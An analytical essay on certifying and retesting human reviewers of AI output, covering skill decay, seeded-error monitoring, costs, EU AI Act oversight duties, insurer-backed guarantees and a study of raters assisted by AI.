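A new model can cause a much larger drop than months without practice. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2.93, enough to find 90% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, and a new release makes errors 30% less distinguishable from sound work. The reviewer's d′ on the new output falls to 0.7 × 2.93, or 2.05. Subtracting 1.645, the cutoff for 5% false alarms, leaves 0.41, which gives a hit rate of about 66%. The reviewer now misses 34% of errors, up from 10%, without having lost any skill. At the 97% survival rate, the same drop would take about two years without practice.

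The 30% is hypothetical. The closest measurement comes from Wen and colleagues' experiment, where people's catch rate for faulty programs fell from 70% to 52%. An ordinary release might have a smaller effect, or even make errors easier to find.

The AI checker also changes, and so do the errors it leaves for people to find. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best agent available in February 2026 caught 47.7% of the bugs in its five most important comments, and the best one available in July caught 71.9% by the same measure.

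If a company used such an agent as its checker and fixed everything it found, the bugs left for people would fall from about 52 in every 100 to 28. The remaining bugs would probably be harder, because the agents did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that a reviewer can find only by reasoning about distant parts of the code. An upgrade to the checker can therefore make a reviewer's examination result out of date even if the model that writes the code stays the same.

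An unchanged error rate does not show that a new release makes the same errors as the old one. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on what conclusions AI test scores can support, describes a set of 100 items in which half the scores rise by 0.20 and half fall by 0.20. The average stays the same although every item's score has changed. The paper also reanalyses data from an experiment that added irrelevant text to test questions. The typical model's average score moved by less than one percentage point, while its scores on individual items moved by nearly seven points on average. That experiment altered the questions and kept the models fixed, but a new version could plausibly shift errors in the same way. A vendor's assurance that the new version is as accurate as the old one is therefore a poor reason to skip retesting reviewers.

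### What should trigger a test

It seems sensible to retest reviewers when the model changes, when the type of work changes, and when the share of errors they catch on the job falls. None of these triggers is an established rule for reviewers of AI output. Ghanem comes close with a recommendation to measure again, after every change of model, vendor or fine-tuning, how far a checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks.

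"Change of model" should cover more than a new version number. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for complying with the EU's AI Act, asks how developers reassess human oversight when the model, data or user interface changes, and whether they have sorted foreseeable changes into types, such as new thresholds, third-party components and security patches. A certifying body could use a similar list to decide in advance which changes require a test, such as a new model, and which don't, such as a security patch that doesn't change the output.

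The employer also has to know when a change happens. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* says that organisations using an AI system need to be told about changes to the model, its safety layer, its information sources and its interface to other software. Permission to use the system can then depend on freezing those parts or on retesting after a declared update.

Many companies instead use a general name for a model, which the vendor can redirect to a newer version. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, reports that it repeated some runs about five months later under such a name, and so could not separate the effects of its settings from changes over time. An employer that couldn't tell whether the model had changed wouldn't know that its reviewers were due for a test. If it pins the version, by specifying the exact release, it can decide when the model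 changes.

A reviewer who moves from website code to payment code may know the AI well and still not know what a dangerous payment error looks like. The work can also change within one type of code if the company changes how it selects items for human review. *Beyond accuracy* notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If a company switches from sending reviewers a random sample to sending only the changes that its checker flags as doubtful, they face harder cases than they did in the examination.

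Monitoring reviewers at work can reveal problems that nobody announced. The main tool is seeded errors, but after a new model is released, these may still imitate the old model's mistakes. Reviewers may then keep catching them, and have excellent records, while missing the new model's mistakes. The employer therefore has to replace the seeded errors soon after each change of model. Ghanem suggests a cruder sign that doesn't depend on seeded errors. A reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes isn't really reviewing.

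### Releases every few weeks

A vendor may release new versions every few weeks, and no company can give everyone a 200-item exam that often. Pinning also helps here, because the company can stay on one version and switch, say, once a quarter. But it gets improvements later, and the vendor may withdraw the old version before the company is ready.

A certifying body can also divide the certificate in two. A base certificate would cover programming knowledge and the ability to find errors unaided. New model releases don't affect these skills, so reviewers would renew this certificate on fixed dates. An endorsement would list the model versions whose errors the reviewer has shown they can find. Pilots similarly need a separate qualification for each type of aircraft. After a release, reviewers would only have to renew the endorsement, by taking a short test on the new model's failures.

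Suppose 20 reviewers each judge 12 faulty changes and 12 sound ones. At ten minutes a change, this takes each reviewer four hours. The team gives 240 verdicts on faulty changes, so it should catch about 216 if its true hit rate is 90%, and about 158 if the rate has fallen to 66%. Chance moves these totals by only about five to seven in either direction, or somewhat more if several reviewers judge the same changes, so the test can easily detect a drop of that size in the team's hit rate.

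The short test is much less reliable for judging individuals than for judging the team. A reviewer who usually finds 90% of errors has an 11% chance of finding nine or fewer of the test's 12, while one who usually finds 66% has a 17% chance of finding ten or more. The company should therefore use the short test to decide whether the team is ready for the new model, and give a longer test to anyone who does very badly.

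For test items, the company can start with the new model's failed attempts at programming tasks that already have good tests, and later add bugs from its own records. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers apply their method to their own code. The method looks for bugs that reviewers pointed out before a change was adopted, and for bugs that somebody reported and fixed afterwards, which it traces back to the change that introduced them. The bugs reported afterwards are probably better test items, because they got past a review. They were also harder for AI agents to catch. The best agent caught 64.2% of them, compared with 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had pointed out.

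Until the team has taken the short test, the company can assign two reviewers to every change that the new model writes. If each independently finds 66% of the errors, together they find 1 − 0.34², or 88%, which is nearly the original 90%. The real figure would be lower because colleagues tend to miss some of the same errors. Two reviewers also raise more false alarms than one.

### One year with 20 reviewers

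The scheme below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented unless the text gives a source. Its parts resemble existing proposals. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in finance, includes a baseline of people's competence before automation, periodic exercises on realistic cases, and minimum practice plus recertification for the staff who oversee the AI. Gan and Gan suggest a minimum of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test, and a supervised return for people who fall below the minimum.

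Suppose a company has 20 people who each review 100 AI-written code changes a week, spending about ten minutes on each. An AI checker comments on every change. The base certificate covers finding functional and security defects in Python changes of up to 300 lines to payment software. The endorsement lists the versions of the code-writing model and the checker. The required standard is to find 90% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate, without the checker.

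Everyone starts with an unaided test of 50 faulty and 50 sound changes, which takes about 17 hours spread over several days. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.93, a test of this length has a standard error of about 0.38. Reviewers who score at least 3.3 pass, those below 2.55 fail, and the rest take another 100 items. If the company hasn't yet introduced the AI, it should hold this test first, so that it can compare later scores with people's skill before they relied on the AI. Everyone takes a new 100-item test after six months, a little sooner than the 7.7 months in the hypothetical calculation.

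For ten changes a week, reviewers practise unaided by recording a verdict before they can see the checker's comments. Because the comments appear afterwards, the checker can still catch errors in those changes, and reviewers immediately learn what they missed, at least when the checker is right. A tenth of the work is roughly the share that American rules require of reactor operators, but it is not known whether that is enough to maintain a code reviewer's skill.

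Four of the 100 changes each reviewer checks every week contain seeded errors, which makes 52 a quarter. The software prevents a seeded change from going live even if the reviewer approves it, and tells the reviewer about the error straight afterwards. Someone who catches 90% of seeded errors misses about five a quarter. The company retests anyone who misses 11 or more. A reviewer with a true hit rate of 90% has a 1.3% chance of missing that many, so with 20 reviewers the company should expect about one unnecessary retest a year. A reviewer whose hit rate has dropped to 66% is almost certain to miss at least 11, but one at 80% does so only about half the time.

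The company also adds up the team's results each week. It expects the team to find about 72 of 80 seeded errors. If they find 53, something has probably affected the whole team, such as an unannounced update, and the company doesn't need to wait for the end of the quarter.

The company pins its models and adopts a new version once a quarter. Each time, everyone takes the four-hour test on new failures. If the team finds fewer than 80% of them, everyone studies the missed errors and takes a second short test. Until the team passes, every change by the new model needs two reviewers.

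American laboratories have a useful procedure for people who fail a proficiency test. *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012) requires everyone who examines Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer to take a test at least once a year, sometimes without notice. If someone fails, the laboratory must schedule a retest within 45 days of learning of the failure. A person who then scores below 90% on ten slides receives training, and the laboratory must have all of that person's later slides re-examined until he or she scores at least 90% on a set of 20. This lets the person keep working while the second examination protects patients.

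The company follows the same steps but holds the retest within two weeks, because in 45 days a reviewer would judge about 600 real changes. After a second failure, the reviewer gets 20 hours of training on the kinds of error he or she missed, and a colleague repeats all of the reviewer's reviews until the reviewer passes a new 100-item test. The colleague also rechecks a sample of earlier approvals, starting with the riskiest code. The reviewer should return to independent work soon after the repeated reviews. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* require physicians who have read too few mammograms to complete their supervised readings within the six months before they resume reading alone.

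Reviewers can appeal if they think a change was wrongly labelled as faulty or sound. Two specialists who don't know who appealed decide within ten working days, and if the reviewer was right, the company corrects everyone's score. A few invalid items can make unnecessary retests much more likely. Yang and colleagues checked 40 of the bugs their method had collected and found that 37 were valid. If the company used such items unchecked, about four of a reviewer's 52 seeded errors each quarter would be invalid. A reviewer who catches 90% of real errors and correctly passes all four invalid ones would have about a 20% chance of an unnecessary retest, up from 1.3%.

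### What the scheme would cost

The estimate below assumes that each item takes one hour to prepare for live work and release tests, and two hours for the examinations, because certificates depend on the examinations. Five reviewers share each seeded change, ten people need the second half of the entry test, and three people need a four-week supervised return.

| Part of the scheme | Hours in the first year |
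|---|---|
| Entry test and six-month test | 833 |
| Extra time for unaided practice, at five minutes a change | 867 |
| Reviewing seeded changes | 693 |
| Four release tests | 320 |
| Preparing and checking all the items | 1,912 |
| Supervised returns and appeals | 300 |
| Total | 4,925 |

At $100 an hour, this comes to about $490,000, or nearly $25,000 per reviewer. The scheme takes about 12% of the team's working time, which is more than a quarter of the time the team spends reviewing. The estimate leaves out software, management and occasional individual retests. The largest cost is preparing items, and several companies could share that cost if they were willing to show one another their code.

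Whether the scheme is worth its cost depends on how many more errors it helps reviewers catch. The team reviews about 100,000 real changes a year. Suppose 1% of them contain a serious error. If the scheme raises the share that reviewers catch from 66% to 90%, they catch about 240 more, at roughly $2,000 each. If it raises the share by only five percentage points, they catch about 50 more, at nearly $10,000 each. A payments company might pay either price, since one bad change can affect thousands of customers. A company that makes internal dashboards probably shouldn't run the full scheme. It could start with seeded errors and release tests to find out whether it has a problem that justifies the rest.

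### Which numbers somebody has measured

| Number | Value in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability the job requires | 8.31 | Calculated from the target and an assumed score for untrained people |
| Capability that survives a month without practice | 97% | Invented |
| Fall in d′ after a release | 30% | Invented |
| Unaided practice | 10% of reviews | Borrowed from reactor rules, with unknown effect on reviewers |
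| Seeded errors | 4% of reviews | Chosen to give 52 a quarter |
| Unnecessary retests | 1.3% per reviewer each quarter | Calculated for a true hit rate of 90% |
| Valid bugs collected from past code | 37 of 40 | Measured by Yang and colleagues |
| Improvement in AI checkers over five months | 47.7% to 71.9% | Measured by Yang and colleagues |
| Hours and wages | As above | Invented |

The two measurements describe test items and AI checkers. Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most for human reviewers, which are how fast their skill fades, how much practice prevents the loss, and how much a typical release lowers their detection rate.

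The company could gradually replace some of these guesses with its own records. If nobody practised and reviewers kept 97% of their capability each month, the team's average would fall from 10.5 to about 8.7 between the entry test and the six-month test. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.8, so even this loss would be barely distinguishable from chance. If the average stayed level, the company still couldn't tell whether the practice had worked or the skill would have lasted anyway. To find out, it could randomly assign half the team to do 5% of its reviews unaided and the other half 15%, and compare the two groups over several years.

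## Who certifies and requires reviewer competence today

A company that ran the scheme in the worked example would do so voluntarily. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require competent people to oversee some AI systems, but it doesn't specify a test, a pass mark or a date for retesting. Certification bodies have an international standard for testing people, though nobody appears to have used it for a scheme that retests reviewers when the AI changes.

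### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider that develops a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. Suppose a bank buys a system that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reflects the amendments of July 2026, the provider has to design the system so that the bank's recruiters can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its rankings correctly, override them and stop the system.

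The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to assign oversight to recruiters with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The bank must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Otherwise it is free to organise its own staff.

The article doesn't specify how much competence is necessary. One recruiter might attend a half-day course and never take a test, while another finds 90% of the wrongly ranked applicants in an unaided test. The bank could claim that both are competent, and an inspector would have no required score to check them against. If the vendor replaces the model, the article doesn't expressly require the bank to reassess either recruiter. A regulator could argue that recruiters must stay competent for as long as the bank uses the system, so one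 who can no longer find its errors no longer qualifies. To prove that a recruiter can no longer find them, the regulator would need the kind of test that the Act doesn't include.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. Two reviewers can still catch fewer false matches than one more accurate reviewer. If each independently catches half of them, together they catch 75%, fewer than a single person who catches 90%.

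These articles cover people who oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, which leaves out most of the reviewers in the earlier examples. Preference raters who compare a chatbot's answers for training and specialists who check a benchmark don't do this, and programmers who approve AI-written code for an ordinary website usually don't either.

### Awareness of automation bias

Knowing about automation bias doesn't ensure that someone will resist it. A recruiter can explain the bias correctly and still accept a bad ranking the same day. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. Although they were trained professionals doing familiar work, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

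*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal article from 2025, argues that the Act is wrong to place the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on providers, or at least on providers alone. The causes of the bias include working conditions, which the deployer controls. If the bank gives recruiters forty seconds per applicant, a warning on the vendor's screen won't help much. The article also doubts that authorities can easily enforce this duty. They can check that the warning exists, but they would have to test the recruiters to learn whether it helped.

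### What changed in 2026

These duties were due to apply to recruitment systems from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to the Omnibus's preamble, the main reasons for the changes were that the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements.

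The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which covers "AI literacy" and applies to all organisations that provide or use AI professionally. They previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate, but now have to take measures that support literacy. The new version adds that they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the preamble, the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller ones.

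Even the stricter version did not require a certificate. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* quotes the European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, which said organisations could keep an internal record of training instead. In the same guidance, the Commission warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. The softer rule is reasonable for most companies, since a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements hardly needs an examination. But it can't fill the gap in Article 26, because a company can now meet its literacy duty without knowing whether its staff learned anything.

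| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that people can effectively oversee | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
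| Article 50(4) | Deployers that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest | A label, unless a person has reviewed the text | 2 August 2026 |

The earlier date for high-risk systems covers the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. The later date covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

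### When human review removes a label

Article 50 of the EU AI Act already gives human review a legal effect. For example, a regional newspaper that publishes an AI-written article about hospital waiting times normally has to tell readers that an AI generated the text. It can leave out the label if either somebody reviews the article or an editor controls its content, and a person or company takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

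The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* counts a text as reviewed only if someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement has deliberately examined its substance. A newspaper can omit the AI label if a health reporter checks an article's waiting times against the hospital's data, but not if an editor only corrects the spelling. Companies that break the labelling rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

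This definition is the most useful one in the Act's official guidance because it distinguishes checking for errors from a token review. But it doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer should find. If the health reporter misses a wrong figure, readers see the error without the label that might have made them suspicious. The newspaper also has a commercial reason to prefer the quickest review that qualifies, since readers may trust an unlabelled article more.

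### Evidence of procedure and false assurance

Bauer argues that Article 14 requires overseers to be capable, but that regulators can't observe capability directly. They can see that a company appointed an overseer and provided training, which he considers poor evidence that the overseer can catch the system's mistakes. He credits the Commission with taking capability seriously in its draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Under those guidelines, adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't actually overturn its output.

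Lawyers and companies have noticed the gap too. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, a paper by academics and staff of an Italian bank, finds that the Act gives providers detailed obligations but limited guidance on how to meet them. In an opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has explained how companies should comply with the competence requirement or who the competent person is supposed to be.

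Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, raises a more serious objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people often can't do what these policies expect of them, so requiring a reviewer creates false assurance and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. Suppose a benefits agency's system wrongly rejects 200 claims a year, and a caseworker has to approve each rejection. If she catches 10% of the mistakes, 180 people are still wrongly denied benefits, and the agency can truthfully tell them that a person approved the decision. Green proposes instead that before using a system, the agency justify and evaluate it, then seek democratic approval.

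One reply is that the law should require a measured result. A regulation could adopt Gan and Gan's fixed minimum, such as finding 90% of errors without the automated checker. The agency would then have to show that its caseworkers catch at least 180 of the 200 wrongful rejections without raising too many false alarms. If they could not, the agency would have to improve the review, add another safeguard or stop using the system.

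This answers much of Green's objection, because an agency could no longer pass off a weak reviewer as a safeguard. But it works only if somebody independent writes the test, since an agency that planted its own errors could choose obvious ones. A single number for every use would also be crude, because a missed error in a benefits claim may do far more harm than one in a library catalogue. And measurement doesn't settle whether the agency should use the system at all. If an eligibility rule is unfair, a caseworker who catches every departure from it still leaves the rule in place. Green's proposal is better on that question, and an agency could follow it and measure its reviewers as well.

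### What the international standard adds

ISO/IEC 17024 has rules on recertification and impartiality that an independent tester could follow, but it applies to certification in every occupation. A scheme for recruiters who oversee ranking software would have to add details that the AI Act lacks, including which errors the recruiters must find, how many they must find, and how soon a new model makes a test result out of date.

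The latest revision of ISO/IEC 17024 covers AI, but mainly how certification bodies use it themselves. *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024*, a notice for a training session from the American accreditation body ANAB, describes new requirements for using and overseeing AI in certification. AI can affect how certification bodies develop schemes, assess candidates, supervise remote examinations and handle appeals.

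Certification bodies therefore face the same problem as the people they might certify. If an AI drafts the examination questions, a subject expert has to check them, and somebody has to check that the expert did it properly. One person at the session asked whether the body needs a marked-up review of every question or only a general note that an expert had done the review. The note would take less work, but it is the same kind of evidence as a company's training record. Planting a few wrong answer keys among the drafts would be a much better test of whether the expert reads them.

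The Omnibus has more detailed rules for organisations that assess AI systems. It introduces codes for types of product, biometric system and underlying technology, so that authorities approve each organisation only for systems it is competent to assess. Similar codes could define the scope of a reviewer's certificate. California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, who also examine systems. Someone on such a registry might audit a bank's ranking software without ever having to find a mistake in a single ranking, so being registered would not show that they are competent to review output.

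### Credentials for neighbouring jobs

Some credentials cover work similar to reviewing AI output. China has a national occupational standard for AI trainers, India has qualifications for data annotators, and software testers can take certificates in generative AI. Private companies also sell certificates in AI oversight. In the United States, employers can use the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework to organise oversight.

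An employer shouldn't infer too much from the name of a credential. Someone trained to label images has learned to apply categories consistently, which helps with reviewing, but may never have searched a fluent report for a false claim. Using AI to write software tests is also useful experience, but the tester may rely on the AI for the skill that an unaided reviewer needs. Before accepting any of these certificates as proof of competence, the employer should check what share of known errors candidates had to find, in which model's output, and when the result expires.

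The entry tests and hidden questions that individual projects give their raters come closest to measuring reviewer competence. They test the actual task, and projects can repeat them whenever the task changes. But the project keeps the results, so a rater who has passed hidden questions for a year usually has nothing to show the next project. Outsiders also can't tell whether the pass mark was demanding or whether the project lowered it when it ran short of raters.

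Checks during the work matter because raters may use AI to do the rating. McClune relays a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded prompts and answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for doing this. A certificate of unaided skill would not have prevented it. The contractors may have been able to judge the answers themselves but preferred to save time. The developer is no better off than if they were incompetent, because it pays for human judgement and gets another model's.

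### Who pays when reviewers are contractors

Permanent employees can take a long examination during working hours and use the result for years, but contractors may work on a project for only a few months. Suppose a contractor reviews AI output for 20 hours a week over 13 weeks, or 260 hours. The 17-hour entry test from the worked scheme would take 6.5% of that time, compared with 1% for an employee who reviews for 1,700 hours a year. A contractor who takes a separate unpaid test for each of four projects a year would spend 68 hours on tests and lose $2,720 in earnings at $40 an hour.

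If every project accepted the same certificate, contractors would need to take only one test. But no single project has much reason to pay for the certificate, because the contractor can take it to a competitor. Companies will tend to prefer their own short tests, which don't count elsewhere. If contractors have to pay instead, some good reviewers will never apply because they can't afford the fee.

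A recent-practice rule would make things worse for people with irregular work. A contractor who spends four months between projects can't make up the missed practice under a colleague's direction, as a reactor operator can. The contractor's certificate would lapse for lack of work, which would make work harder to find. A certifying body could avoid this by letting people practise on retired test cases, or by letting anyone returning from a break take a test instead of meeting the practice minimum.

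Testing could also open the work to more people. Some of the projects described earlier required a master's degree, or a doctorate or publications, before candidates could show their ability. A fair examination would show that a person without those qualifications who finds 95% of the planted errors is a better reviewer than a professor who finds 60%. The examination fee would have to be low, which AI developers could make possible by paying into a common fund according to how much human review they buy. The fund would also keep the certifying body from depending on one company that needs its own raters to pass.

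### A promise backed by an insurer

If regulators don't measure reviewers' competence and employers won't pay to certify it, clients might still get some evidence of it from a contract. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) proposes that firms using AI promise to pay clients when an AI error gets past their reviewers. A firm with better reviewers would expect to pay less often, so it could afford a promise that a worse firm could not. An insurer would back the promise and assess the firm's skill. Bauer discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy, and the proposal is so far only a mathematical model.

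The idea is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose two translation agencies use an AI that fails on 5% of jobs. Reviewers at the skilled agency miss 10% of these failures, and those at the weaker agency miss 50%. Clients can prove 80% of the missed failures. The expected cost of the promise on each job is:

0.05 × 0.8 × share of failures missed × amount promised

Each agency has $10,000 to back its promise. Promising that amount costs the skilled agency $40 per job and the weaker one $200. If clients pay $100 more per job to an agency that makes the promise, the skilled agency gains $60 per job by making it, and the weaker one would lose $100. Only the skilled agency makes the promise, so clients can tell the two apart without testing anyone.

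This works while the extra payment is between $40 and $200. On larger jobs, where clients will pay more than $200 extra for skill, the weaker agency would make the promise too. The skilled agency then needs a bigger promise than its own money can support, and turns to an insurer. Suppose the insurer covers another $90,000, charges exactly the loss it expects, and knows that half of all agencies are of each kind:

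| Who stands behind the promise | Amount promised | Cost to skilled agency | Cost to weaker agency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency alone | $10,000 | $40 | $200 | $160 |
| Insurer that doesn't inspect | $100,000 | $1,120 | $1,280 | $160 |
| Insurer whose inspection reveals skill half the time | $100,000 | $760 | $1,640 | $880 |
| Insurer whose inspection always reveals skill | $100,000 | $400 | $2,000 | $1,600 |

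An insurer that doesn't inspect charges both agencies the same premium, $1,080. Their costs differ only on the $10,000 that each agency still risks itself, so the gap stays at $160 even though the promise is ten times as large. The skilled agency also pays $720 more than its own risk justifies, which subsidises the weaker agencies on the insurer's books. The promise now distinguishes the agencies only on jobs where clients will pay between $1,120 and $1,280 extra. Bauer proves the general result that an insurer's money widens this range of jobs only to the extent that the insurer inspects.

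Insurers may not want to inspect the firms they cover. In Bauer's scenario, an insurer that sets premiums by profession and never inspects pays out about 26% of the premiums it collects from skilled firms. With full inspection it pays out 80%, because it can no longer overcharge them. He suggests that insurers sell inspection as a separate, published feature of a policy, so that the firms that benefit from it can pay for it. But if clients learn the results, they no longer need the promise to tell firms apart. Bauer treats this as a limit on his scheme, but clients would lose little, because the insurer would have become a certifying body.

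Deciding what the insurer would inspect is harder. Bauer mentions training logs, staffing rosters and drills in handling exceptions. Logs and rosters are the same procedural evidence that he finds inadequate when a regulator relies on it. Only the drills come close to showing how many errors reviewers catch, and to measure that properly the insurer, like any other examiner, would need known errors and sound controls. His scheme would give somebody with money at stake a reason to pay for testing, but it wouldn't replace it.

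The promise also wouldn't help clients tell good preference raters from bad ones. Its cost depends on whether a client can prove that a particular firm missed a particular failure. Clients can rarely prove this about a rater's mistakes, so the promise would cost good and bad raters almost nothing.

Courts could be another obstacle. If clients can prove only half of the missed failures, the firm would have to promise twice the loss from each one to compensate them fully on average. Since 2015, English courts have enforced such sums only if they are not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the client, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the upkeep of human skill as one. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* he models how courts and clients could get stuck, with courts seeing no interest to protect until clients buy such promises, and clients not buying them until courts will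 enforce them. He set the model's numbers from legal sources rather than estimating them from cases.

Bauer acknowledges that no insurer sells such a policy and that no study measures how the share of errors reviewers catch depends on their practice, the relationship his scheme relies on. His model also allows an outcome in which nobody makes a promise. He proposes two tests but has run neither. One would compare how firms whose insurers inspect them and firms whose insurers don't changed the jobs they guarantee after exclusions for generative AI began to appear in general liability insurance in January 2026. The other would ask corporate buyers to choose between hypothetical offers. If buyers would pay no more for a promise when an insurer had audited the firm's drills, the model would be wrong about what makes the promise persuasive.

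## What certification cannot do when AI exceeds the reviewers

Certification can help only if a competent reviewer can find the AI's errors. Qualified people can judge some output on their own and other output only with help from a tool. Some output is so long or difficult that nobody can judge it in the time available.

### Alone, with help, or not in time

A pharmacist who checks a discharge letter for a wrong dose can judge the dose without help. Certification works best for this kind of review, because the examination selects people who find such errors and the retests show when a reviewer needs more practice.

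A fact-checker who has five minutes to check a claim about Hungarian tax law may need a tool that finds and translates the relevant passage. Her verdict then depends on both her and the tool, so the certificate has to cover them together. It should name the tool and its version, and be based on her d′ when she uses that tool.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the mathematical soundness of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI hasn't published it. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, anyone who needs a sound verdict on it can't get one. A certificate could show that the five physicists know the field and have caught errors in shorter proofs, but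 it would give no assurance about this one. A certifying body also couldn't use such proofs as adjudicated cases, because they have no sound verdict to grade reviewers against.

Whether a reviewer can judge a piece of output often depends on how much time they have. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, notes that a reviewer may have to read a whole book to judge a coherent summary of it. An editor could do that in two days but not in ten minutes, so an employer who allows only ten minutes would gain more from allowing extra time than from paying for a certificate.

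Even where people can judge the output without help, passing a test is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch kinds of error that the test didn't contain. Suppose a reviewer finds 90% of the errors in a test, but a fifth of the errors at work are of a kind that the test writers had never seen. The reviewer might find all of those or none, so their overall hit rate could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. Adding more test items of the old kinds wouldn't narrow that range. The range probably widens as AI overtakes the reviewers, because test writers can only plant errors that they understand.

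### Raters who corrected fewer errors with help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people and AI judge the kind of material that overseers of AI have to check. In some tasks the raters decided whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous, and in others whether a chatbot was lying. The study used 3,957 items from eight datasets, and 416 raters recruited online gave 35,613 judgements. At least three people rated each item in each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer as the committee's. They chose tasks on which a model had scored below 70% in screening, so that both people and AI could make many errors.

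Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of the items. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%, but often on different ones:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whose answer to use would be right 78.0% of the time. Errors overlapped less between people and a model than between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so a person's answer added more new information than a second model's.

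That information was hard to use. The researchers tried to choose automatically between the committee's answer and the model's, mostly by comparing how confident each was. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure. Even with the best rule for each combination, the chosen answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone.

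Shi and colleagues also gave raters two forms of help. In one, Sonnet offered three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, suggested answers to those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Form of help | Committee accuracy overall | Where the AI was wrong | Where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
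| Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy rose by two points with the smaller questions, but the committees corrected fewer of Gemini's errors. Gemini got about 366 of every 1,000 items wrong, and the committees answered about 132 of those correctly without help and only about 80 with it. An employer that already has Gemini's answers pays people mainly for those corrections.

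Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. Unaided committees recognised 89.7% of unsafe detailed plans, but this fell to 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions. Offering alternatives didn't prevent lost corrections. When Sonnet's favourite answer to a lie-detection item was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

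Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the change. They collected data for the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed. Each form of help also used a different model, which makes it impossible to separate the method's effect from the model's. On two datasets, the models could search the web when scored alone but not when helping raters.

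The raters were paid online workers, and trained specialists might defer less. The AI was only about as accurate as the committees, so the results don't show what happens when an AI is far more accurate. Still, corrections fell by 14 to 16 points with two models and two forms of help, so a certifying body has enough reason to check for the same effect in its own candidates.

To measure what a reviewer contributes, the certifying body has to score corrections of the AI's errors separately from overall accuracy. Suppose an examiner gives two reviewers 100 items along with the AI's answers, ten of which are wrong. One reviewer accepts all 100. The other corrects seven of the wrong answers but changes seven right answers to wrong ones. Both end up with 90 correct answers, but the employer would get the same answers without the first reviewer. The examiner should also report how many right answers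 each reviewer made wrong.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

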